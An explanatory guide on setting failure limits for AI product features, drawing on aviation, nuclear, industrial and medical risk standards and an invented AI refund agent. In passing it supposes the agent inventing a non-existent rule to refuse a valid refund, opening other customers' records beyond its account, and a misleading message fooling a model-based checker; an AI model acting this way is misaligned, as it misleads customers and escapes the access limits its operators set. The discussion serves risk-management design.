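# How much failure to accept in an AI product, and how to set the limit

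## What does it mean to set a limit on failure in an AI product?

A failure limit is the highest rate at which an organisation accepts one kind of failure from a product, such as one wrong payment in every thousand. Safety-critical industries have used such limits for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which applies their practice to AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as producing text), reports that these fields all tie reliability to the consequences of failure and set specific target probabilities for catastrophic failures. Teams that put AI models into ordinary products now have to set limits too, usually with less experience. Their features work most of the time, but testing before launch cannot remove the remaining failures, so the team has to decide which ones to accept.

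A limit of zero failures is seldom workable. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's book on keeping large online services running, gives the economic reason: one more step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before it, and a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is up 99.99% of the time from one that is up 99.999%. That argument is about downtime, though. An unreliable phone hides a brief outage but not a letter sent to the wrong person, and much of the difficulty in setting limits for AI comes from failures like the misdirected letter.

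### One score for very different failures

In this invented example, an online shop's AI agent decides 100,000 refund requests a month. Staff used to decide them for $5 each, and the agent does it for $1. Staff get 2% of decisions wrong, and a wrong decision costs $50 on average. At the same volume, staff would make 2,000 wrong decisions a month, costing $100,000. The agent can also look up customer records to do its job, so it could show one customer another's data.

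Suppose the team grades a large sample of the agent's conversations as acceptable or not and reports that the agent is 98% accurate. Over a month, about 2,000 conversations contain something wrong. All of them could be clumsy replies, stiff in tone or too long, which is a writing problem. But if ten of them instead show a stranger's address and order history, the shop has a privacy breach every three days. The score is 98% in both cases because it counts a clumsy reply and a leaked record equally.

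Google's engineers make the same point with an app that stores contacts. When profile pictures sometimes fail to load, the engineers fix the problem promptly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while they find the cause. Google still treats the share of successful requests as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but this doesn't suit the refund agent because its failures are not alike.

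To set a limit, a team therefore needs to ask where the feature can fail, how badly and how often, rather than whether it works. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) describes risk in the same three parts, as a scenario that leads to a shortfall, the likelihood of that scenario and its consequences. A team that wants to know where an agent can fail will start from a harm, such as a leaked address, and work back to the conversations that could produce it, whereas a team that wants to know whether the agent works will try typical requests. Existing safety tests for AI models often do neither. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that they have largely checked whether a model complies with harmful requests or flatters its user, and a refund agent could pass both checks and still pay the wrong people.

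### The vocabulary

Writers on risk use these words loosely, and two people who agree on a limit can still argue about it because they mean different things by "risk". The meanings below are the ones that matter for an AI product.

| Term | Meaning | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | An output or action that is wrong or harmful for the feature's purpose, whether or not the software reports an error | The agent refuses a valid refund |
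| Hazard | A situation the feature can create that could lead to harm | The agent has the wrong customer's record open |
| Severity | How bad the consequences of a failure are for the people affected | Slight for a stiff phrase, serious for a leaked address |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is | Leaks are rare but serious |
| Risk tolerance | How much risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims | Managers put up with some wrong refunds for the sake of lower costs |
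| Failure limit | Risk tolerance as a number: the highest accepted rate of one kind of failure, per request or per period | For instance, wrong decisions on at most 2% of requests |
| Safeguard | Anything that makes a failure rarer, less severe or easier to catch | A check that blocks lookups outside the customer's own account |
| Residual risk | The risk left after all safeguards are in place | The leaks that get past the check |
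| Baseline | The failure rate of whatever the feature replaces | The staff's 2% |

A hazard can occur without causing a failure. For example, the agent may open the wrong record but take nothing from it and answer correctly, so no customer is worse off. Hazards like this usually outnumber the failures they lead to, so a team that counts them gets an earlier warning than one that waits for complaints.

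A limit also has to apply to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, because that is what reaches people outside the company. If the model tries to open the wrong record 100 times a month and a check stops 99 of the attempts, customers are exposed to one, and that is the number to compare with the limit. Engineers still need the model's own error rate to know how many errors the check is stopping.

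### Who supplies the number

The US government's general guidance on AI risk does not give a figure for how much failure to accept. That guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. In its first chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST defines risk tolerance as the "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives" of an organisation or anyone else with a role in an AI system. NIST states in Section 1.1.2 that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends heavily on the particular use and shifts as systems, policies and norms change. Laws and industry rules may set the tolerance for some products. Where no guidelines exist, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

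Leaving each organisation to set its own limit is defensible for an agency whose readers range from hospitals to toy makers, but it means the method doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what organisations should achieve, has an organisation determine and document its risk tolerances (item Map 1.5) and later demonstrate that the system's residual risk does not exceed them (item Measure 2.6). A company could meet both items with a very generous tolerance. NIST does say that development and deployment should stop where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. But the shop must still judge whether ten leaked records a month count as severe harm. NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the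 White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but these changes would not add a numerical limit.

NASA defines risk tolerance more narrowly, as a limit on the acceptable probability of falling short of a stated objective, which is close to what the table calls a failure limit. NASA calls the looser idea of how much risk the leadership is willing to take on "risk posture", and each project's tolerances follow from it. In one NASA example, a science module should weigh 50 kg. Engineers can turn a general wish to keep the module light into a limit on the probability that it exceeds 50 kg, and pass the decision to a higher level if the estimated probability goes above that limit.

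Product companies rarely have that chain of command. Google notes that in safety-critical systems, the tolerance for failure is typically part of the product's basic definition. At Google it tends to be less clear, so reliability engineers have to work with the product's owners to turn business goals into explicit objectives, which Google admits is difficult. The shop's managers have the same work to do when they say they want refunds to be "fast and fair", because that is a business goal and not yet an explicit objective.

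Putting off the conversation would not let them avoid the decision. NASA distinguishes deliberately accepting a risk from accepting it because nobody recognised what a decision implied. A shop that launches its agent with no limit on leaks has accepted some rate of leaks and will find out that rate from its customers.

### What an AI feature takes away

Teams have long set reliability targets for ordinary software, but the practice relies on several things that a feature running on a language model lacks.

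A conventional refund program follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the same request normally gets the same answer, and one test is enough to check each case. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same complaint about a broken lamp may lead to a refund on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Developers can reduce the randomness, but rewording the complaint may still change the result. One passed test shows that the agent can get the case right, but it takes many trials to find out how often it does.

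The team also has to decide what counts as a failure before it can measure the failure rate. Nobody could write a full specification for the refund agent, because customers describe their problems in their own words and raise situations the refund policy doesn't cover. On some requests, two experienced clerks would disagree. A stricter or looser reading of the policy changes the measured failure rate even when the agent stays the same.

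Wrong answers also produce no error signal. When ordinary software breaks, it often crashes or returns an error code, and monitoring tools count the codes. At Google, for example, a service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99% may return 250 errors that day and still meet its target. By that measure, the refund agent could have a perfect month, answering every customer promptly and politely, while getting thousands of decisions wrong. It therefore matters whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls this predictability and treats it as one of four dimensions of reliability. An agent that flagged its doubtful cases would help reveal some of the errors that monitoring tools miss.

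Updates add to the risk. A clerk who misreads the new returns policy gets only her own cases wrong, and a colleague may notice. But because one model decides all 100,000 requests, a new version that misapplies the policy does so in every case it affects, from its first hour. The shop may not even choose when the update happens, since many companies rent their models from an outside developer. NIST warns that the developer may measure risk differently from the company that deploys the model, and may not be open about how it does so.

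Even the comparison with staff is less reliable than it looks. NIST considers some human baseline necessary for systems that replace human work, but finds it hard to make systematic because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The shop knows that its staff get 2% of decisions wrong, but an agent with the same error rate may fail on quite different requests, and the staff figure doesn't cover errors that a clerk would never make. NIST adds that results from a controlled test may differ from what happens in real use, and that some risks stay hidden early on and grow as a system changes, so a team that checks its limit only once, before launch, will soon be relying on old evidence.

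### Continuous risk management

Software engineers met a version of this difficulty well before language models. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Defense, began studying risk in large software projects in January 1990. *Continuous Risk Management Guidebook* (Dorofee, Walker and colleagues, 1996) describes the practice that resulted. It contrasts this practice with a project whose managers assess the risks once, during initial planning, deal with the major ones and never reassess them. The guidebook lists "Once is enough" among the excuses for not managing risk.

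The guidebook relies more on experience than on measurement. In one of its cases, a defence programme noticed early that extra equipment might push an aircraft over its weight limit, and so avoided a year's delay. Dorofee and colleagues concede that nobody can say with confidence what a prevented problem would have cost. The practice spread anyway. NASA's *Continuous Risk Management Course* (1999) used forms and tools from the guidebook, and the loop remains in the agency's current procedure, which took effect in April 2022 and binds its employees. NASA now pairs the loop with an earlier step, in which managers compare the alternatives and set the performance they require. The loop is then meant to keep possible shortfalls "within tolerable limits", in the words of NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), but those limits have to be set outside the loop.

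The loop has six functions: identify, analyse, plan, track, control and communicate. The refund agent's leak can go through all of them.

To identify the risk, the team writes it down in the form that Dorofee and colleagues recommend, as a present condition and a possible loss: the agent can open any customer's record, so it may show one customer another's data. Stating the condition shows the team something it can change. The wording also separates risks from problems, which are no longer uncertain. The guidebook's example of a problem is a flight control system that has already become unstable in testing. A leak that happened yesterday is also a problem, and the shop should already be dealing with it.

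Next the team analyses how likely the leak is, how severe it would be and how soon it could happen. Suppose that tests point to one leak in 50,000 requests. Even that low rate means two leaks a month. NASA includes the uncertainty of the estimate in this step, and here the uncertainty is large, because estimates of such rare events rest on very few cases. NASA also warns against stopping at a list of separate risks, because some decisions about a crewed spacecraft require the total probability of losing the crew from all causes. The shop's limit likewise has to cover all leaks combined, whether they come from a mistaken lookup or from a customer who pretends to be somebody else.

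Planning means choosing what to do about the risk. NASA allows a manager to accept a risk and document why, mitigate it, watch it for early signs of change, research it further, pass it to a higher level, or close it once it has gone or has shrunk below a set threshold. The shop's engineers mitigate the risk by adding a check outside the model that lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's account. They also agree in advance who may switch off record lookups altogether, and on what evidence.

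To track the risk before anyone gets hurt, the team measures the hazard by counting the lookups that the check blocks each week. To control the risk, it compares those counts with the plan and makes corrections if they diverge. Suppose the number of blocked lookups climbs from five a week to 300 just after a model update. No customer has seen anything yet, but the shop now depends on the check far more than it did when it judged the check good enough. NASA sets thresholds for this purpose, which trigger a response when a measurement passes them. For more common failures, such as wrong refunds, an error budget (the number of failures that the limit allows in a period) can serve a similar purpose.

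Communication is part of every other step. Dorofee and colleagues make it their core principle because the people who work on a project every day are the best at finding its risks. In the shop, that may be the support clerk who takes the first call from a customer puzzled by a stranger's order, and she needs a quick way to reach the engineers. NASA also requires that one named person, never a committee, be accountable for each decision to accept a risk.

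The guidebook also cautions that fixing one risk may create another. The shop's new check stops the agent from opening other people's accounts. If a man's aunt bought him the lamp as a present, the agent now refuses his return because the order is in her account, even though he has every right to return it. The team then has to identify this as a new risk.

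## How do aviation and industrial safety decide how much failure is acceptable?

Aviation regulators have put numbers on acceptable failure since the 1960s, and British industrial regulators since the 1980s. Aviation regulators used the accident record to set a total acceptable risk, then divided it among the ways an aircraft's systems can fail. Britain's safety regulator started from the risks of death that people already lived with. Neither group of regulators treats its numbers as enough on their own.

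### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators require any system failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. This limit is the product of three round numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the limit's history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough.

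British officials did the arithmetic for Concorde. In the 1960s they took severe accidents to happen about once in every million flight hours. They estimated that about 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that accidents of that kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours. To prove this for a whole aircraft, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the officials came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions (states, such as a total loss of steering, that would cause a crash) and gave each one an equal share:

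10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, which is stronger support for the figure than the original calculation.

The calculation also started from a baseline. Aircraft were gaining more critical systems, and the FAA wanted to ensure that these did not make a catastrophic accident more likely. The refund shop could likewise start from its staff's error record, use it to set a total for the agent, and then divide that total among the ways the agent can fail.

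The total risk of a crash can be much higher than the limit for any one failure condition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years flies 75 million hours in all. Over those hours, one catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an expected 0.075 crashes, and 100 such conditions would cause 7.5. The FAA warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. Manufacturers use them to judge one condition at a time, and the total depends on how many conditions there are and how far below the limit each one is.

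For less severe failures the FAA allows higher probabilities:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Physical discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers, a crew working less efficiently | About 1 in 100,000 |
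| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

Starting with minor failures, each more severe class has a ceiling 100 times lower than the one before. The FAA doesn't ask for a calculation for minor failures, since ordinary industry practice already keeps them rare enough. It counts extra work for the crew as harm even when nobody gets hurt, because an overloaded crew is less able to deal with the next failure.

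### Two qualifications

A manufacturer cannot use the table to justify a design in which one broken part would bring down the aircraft. If the failure of a single valve would cause a crash, the FAA rejects the design even if engineers calculate that the valve fails only once in ten billion hours. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the aircraft would survive. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not realistically happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for it.

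The rule protects against mistakes in the estimates. If the valve's estimated failure rate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, nothing else prevents the crash. Two independent parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which on paper is the same probability as the valve's. But engineers can check a rate of one in 100,000 hours against service records, and if one of the two rates were wrong by a factor of ten, the pair would still fail together only about once in a billion hours.

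All of this depends on the parts being independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Two computers on one power supply are not independent, and neither are two built from the same mistaken requirement. The refund shop would break this rule if it asked a second copy of the same AI model to approve the agent's record lookups, because one misleading message could fool both copies. The shop's account check is a conventional program that does not read the message, so the message would not fool it.

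The FAA also regulates failures that nobody notices. Aircraft manufacturers must eliminate these hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. One method the FAA accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could stay hidden at or below 1 in 1,000. The shop's account check could fail this way, because if it silently stops working, the failure has no effect until the agent requests the wrong record. If the check breaks about once in 1,000 days, testing it daily would meet the FAA's limit, while testing it weekly would exceed the limit sevenfold.

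The FAA also says that a design that meets the figures offers "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to show compliance. The figures apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as the failure of parts with known failure rates. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. For design mistakes, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying the result, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

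### Tolerable risk in Britain

The British framework sets its main limits on a person's chance of dying in a year. It grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries.

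HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible. This gives three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
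| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | The operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million for both groups | Regulators do not usually press for more, provided the operator follows good practice |

HSE compared these levels with familiar dangers. One in 1,000 was roughly the yearly risk in the most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining, and one in a million was the risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. It applies to people who have the risk imposed on them for the wider good of society.

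HSE calls the figures guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. A low average can also hide an unfair risk. In the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and their tenants, often young people, faced a higher risk than everybody else.

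ALARP matters most in this framework because the duty applies throughout the wide region between the two lines. Its meaning comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave a precaution out only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

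HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for sites with major chemical hazards, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. Suppose an operator at a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being killed by a faulty vessel, and an alarm would reduce this to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years the alarm would prevent 0.018 deaths on average, which is worth about £30,000, so a £100,000 alarm would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But the guidance mentions a suggestion that, for the highest risks, costs might have to reach ten times the benefit before they count as grossly disproportionate. By that standard, the company would have to buy the alarm if it cost less than about £300,000. HSE never set a formula for how this multiple should increase with the risk.

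HSE also tells its inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a precaution. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Inspectors mostly compare a company's precautions with established good practice for its kind of work, so an explicit calculation is necessary only where no such practice exists. HSE warns that a precaution is not good practice merely because the whole industry uses it. The duty covers health and safety, so it would not bind the refund shop, but if the shop borrowed the method, it would have little established practice to copy.

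The test of gross disproportion is now in dispute. In *Quantum v Baker*, a Supreme Court judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. A government taskforce has since recommended replacing it with a plain test of proportionality, in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025). The government responded in March 2026 and intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the work was behind schedule, with some clarifications of how to define risk more than 90 days late.

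### Do companies apply the targets correctly?

Some chemical engineers say that companies often get these targets wrong. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, trace many of the errors to confusing two measures. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a year from all the hazards they face. Societal risk takes into account how many people an accident would kill. Suppose two accidents are equally likely, but one would kill a single worker and the other would kill that worker and 99 more. The worker's individual risk is the same in both cases, but the societal risk is 100 times as high in the second.

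The measures have different limits. Under HSE's main criterion for large accidents, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance of happening is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this from a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Its guidance for chemical sites then extended the criterion to other accidents, allowing a higher frequency for those that kill fewer people. The limit for an accident that kills one person is 1 in 100 a year for the whole site. The limit for an individual worker's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year, so a company that confused the two would be wrong by a factor of ten.

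Even a careful analyst can misjudge who bears the most risk. In one example from Stanley and colleagues, an accident would kill six of the 30 operators, who take turns on shift, and four of the eight maintenance technicians. More operators would die, but each technician has a 50% chance of being among the dead if the accident happens, compared with 20% for each operator.

Companies also forget that the limits apply to the combined risk from all hazards, while an engineer usually studies one accident at a time. Stanley and colleagues divide the limit by ten to leave room for other accidents, a rule of thumb they call "very generic". For an existing site, they start from the middle of the tolerable region, at 1 in 1,000 a year for an accident with one death, which gives a target of 1 in 10,000. For a new site, their target is 1 in 100,000. The paper's explanation of the new-site target mistakenly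 gives 1 in 10,000 both before and after the division by ten, but its table has the right figure.

Stanley and colleagues base their claim that misuse is common mostly on their experience at a consultancy that carries out such assessments, and they give no count of how many they reviewed or how many were wrong. They also cite outside evidence, including a 2009 HSE finding that companies generally justified their targets poorly. The errors they found left some sites under-protected and others paying for equipment they did not need, and sometimes several errors in one assessment cancelled out. Their advice to put societal risk first at major sites is more debatable, because HSE's policy, in the guidance they drew on, was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

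The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that some safety targets in Britain's nuclear industry had become too strict. The nuclear regulator publishes levels below which its inspectors should stop asking for more evidence, but according to the review, companies and inspectors treat such levels as targets to reach. For radiation doses to people outside a site, the level is 0.02 millisieverts a year, about a quarter of the dose from one transatlantic flight. This figure is HSE's one-in-a-million annual risk of death divided by the 5% that each sievert of radiation is assumed to add to the risk of death. The average person in the UK receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural and medical sources. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose levels because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

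The taskforce worked from selected cases, and its reforms are meant to speed up nuclear construction. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), object that the government's programme rests on assumption and downplays safety risks. But the taskforce did not blame the original framework, which it considered highly effective when interpreted properly. Together, the two sources make it credible that companies misapply the targets in both directions, but neither can show how often.

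The refund shop could easily confuse individual and societal risk. At one leak in 50,000 requests, it exposes 24 customers' records a year. If it has 240,000 customers, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being affected that year. Both figures are correct, so a limit on leaks has to state which one it refers to. It should also cover the size of a single leak, because 24 separate leaks and one leaked file with 24 customers' records give the same yearly total. HSE observes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and customers may well feel the same about their data.

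### Safety functions and medical devices

Other standards set limits on a safeguard, or on the balance between risk and benefit. IEC 61508 is a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as a device that shuts a valve before a tank overflows. It defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, the safeguard must fail fewer than one in ten times it is needed. Each further level divides that limit by ten, reaching one in 10,000 at level 4. For safeguards that work continuously, the limit ranges from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

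Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the safeguard to the target. If a tank would overflow and kill somebody once every 50 years, and the company's target is once every 10,000 years, the safeguard must make such deaths 200 times rarer. It can therefore fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which calls for level 2. By the same measure, an account check in the refund shop that stops 99 of every 100 wrong lookups is at the border between levels 1 and 2.

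However, a good failure rate would not qualify the check for either level, because the numerical limits apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software faults come from mistakes in specification or programming, not wear, so the standard instead prescribes stricter development and testing methods at each level. The FAA makes the same distinction between parts with known failure rates and errors in design.

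ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has no numerical limits. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and reduce risks in a fixed order of preference: safer design, then protective measures, then warnings and training. If a risk still fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefit outweighs it. An implanted defibrillator can cause infections and deliver painful shocks by mistake, but it may be acceptable for a patient who would be likely to die of a heart rhythm disorder without it. The manufacturer must also judge whether all the remaining risks together are acceptable.

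This comparison includes only health benefits, not the device manufacturer's profit. If the shop applied a similar rule to its refund agent, it could count quicker refunds as a benefit to customers, but not the $4 it saves on each request unless it passed some of that money on to them.

### What a new AI feature lacks

All these methods draw on experience that a new AI feature often does not have. Officials started from an accident rate when they set the one-in-a-billion limit, and they could estimate that rate only because aircraft had already flown many millions of hours and people notice crashes. A new refund agent may have a few weeks of logs, with most of its wrong decisions unmarked. Using another system's record is difficult too. The FAA lets manufacturers rely on the service history of a similar system, but they have to identify the differences and explain why the history still applies.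 A team would need to do the same for an agent that performed well in another shop with a different returns policy and different tools.

Aircraft engineers can also look up how often a part such as a pump or a sensor fails, and combine those rates to estimate the risk for a whole system. No such catalogue exists for the ways a language model can misread a returns policy. Even a complex system may fail in only a few ways. The FAA gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The equipment can raise a false alarm, give misleading information or stop predicting. A team can likewise describe an AI agent's failures by their effects, but it cannot calculate their rates from the agent's parts.

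An AI feature also changes often. The FAA's approval covers a particular design, and a manufacturer that changes it must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. With an AI agent, the supplier updates the model, and the shop's staff may rewrite the agent's instructions every week. Testing cannot fully make up for these changes. The FAA accepts that engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, and no affordable sample of requests could confirm a failure rate near one in a billion.

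When there isn't enough data on a new kind of aircraft system, the FAA tells manufacturers to build extra caution into the analysis or the design. They can then use data collected in service to relax the precautions, for example by allowing more time between inspections. Similarly, the shop could let the agent see only the disputed order at first, then open the rest of the customer's account to it after some months of records have shown how often it requests the wrong order.

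## Where can an AI feature fail, and how badly?

The refund shop can work out what would happen if a language model misread a returns policy, even though it cannot look up how often that happens. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis, and they begin it long before a system goes into service. Three of their methods suit an AI feature. Functional hazard assessment starts from the feature's purpose, failure mode and effects analysis starts from its parts, and system-theoretic process analysis starts from how those parts control one another.

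### Three ways to look for failures

In a functional hazard assessment, the team lists the feature's functions and asks what would happen if each were absent, wrong, late or unwanted. One of the refund agent's functions is to pay refunds. If the payment is absent, a customer with an approved refund gets nothing. If it is wrong, she gets the wrong amount. A late payment may arrive after her credit card bill is due, and an unwanted one goes to somebody who only asked a question. The team doesn't need to know how the model works, so it can do the assessment before anyone writes code. Aircraft manufacturers use the same method to sort failures into the aviation severity classes.

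In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each component or step in turn, lists the ways it can fail, and traces the causes of each failure and its effect on the final result. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical process that includes an AI prediction, and groups the causes of a wrong prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and improper input. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also covers tools, people and attackers, with causes such as a supplier changing the format of its data, edits to the documents that a model uses, and staff who trust the output too readily or don't know whom to alert. For the refund agent, one entry might be an out-of-date policy document, which would make the agent refuse returns that the new policy allows. No error message would appear, but comparing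 the document with the published policy each week would reveal the problem.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is unsuitable for AI. Engineers developed the method for hardware parts with known failure rates, whereas software fails because of mistakes in its design. FMEA also examines one component at a time, so it can miss failures that arise only in the whole system. These are good reasons not to calculate an AI feature's failure rate from an FMEA, but weaker reasons not to use one as a checklist of causes, warning signs and remedies, which is closer to what *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes.

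System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines its four steps, which might go like this for the refund agent:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the shop's money, and the hazard is a second payment for the same refund.
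2. It draws a diagram of who controls what. The agent sends instructions to the payment system, which reports back, and a clerk can overrule the agent.
3. For each instruction, it asks when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon would be unsafe. One unsafe instruction is an order to pay a refund that has already gone through.
4. It looks for scenarios that would produce the unsafe instruction. Suppose the payment system is busy and takes 40 seconds to confirm a payment. The agent waits 30 seconds, as its instructions require, and tries again. The customer gets both payments.

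Both parts work correctly in this scenario. The agent followed its instructions and the payment system made the payments requested, so each would pass if tested alone. To prevent the double payment, engineers have to change how the two work together, for example by numbering each refund so that the payment system ignores a repeat.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the software that validates the output and the engineer on call. The hazards it finds include a report emailed while validation errors remain unresolved, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. According to the paper, the main obstacle to wider use of STPA is the amount of expert labour it takes. A small team could run a functional hazard assessment on the whole feature and use STPA only for the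 actions that move money or open customer records.

### Grading the refund agent's failures

Once the team has a list of failures, it needs to say how bad each one is. Four levels are enough for the refund agent:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nuisance | Irritation or a little lost time, with nothing to put right |
| Recoverable loss | A limited loss of money, time or access that the shop can make good or absorb |
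| Serious harm | Lasting harm to one person or a few, which no payment fully undoes |
| Intolerable harm | Lasting harm to many people, or danger to anyone's life or safety |

A functional hazard assessment might then produce these six failures, among others:

| Function | What goes wrong | Failure | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the customer | Absent | The agent never replies, so the customer has to write again | Nuisance |
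| Pay the refund | Late | An approved refund arrives a week late | Nuisance |
| Decide the request | Wrong | The agent refuses a valid refund | Recoverable loss |
| Pay the refund | Unwanted | The agent pays the same refund twice | Recoverable loss |
| Look up a record | Wrong | The agent shows a customer a stranger's address and orders | Serious harm |
| Look up a record | Unwanted | The agent sends one customer the records of thousands of others | Intolerable harm |

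These grades are for a typical case. The same failure can have a different grade depending on whether anyone can reverse it, whether the user notices it, and how many people it affects.

The shop can pay a wrongly refused refund the next day, but it can't undo revealing an address to a stranger. Khlaaf's severity scale, which builds on a US military standard, similarly puts significant environmental damage in the second-highest class if it is reversible and in the highest if it is not.

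Even a reversible failure stays unrepaired if nobody notices it. The shop's accounts will show a double payment, but if the agent refuses a valid refund and cites a plausible rule that doesn't exist, the customer may believe it and give up. The loss is small for a $50 lamp, but the refusal does serious harm if the item was a $2,000 wheelchair that doesn't work and the customer can't afford another.

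A late refund is a nuisance to one customer. But if a faulty update delays every refund for a week at the end of the month, some customers will miss a rent payment or pay overdraft fees, and the failure becomes a recoverable loss. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes the number of people affected in its scale of harm to patients. One death is "major" on this scale, and several deaths are "catastrophic". Inconvenience also moves up a class when it affects more than one patient.

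### How severe are real AI errors?

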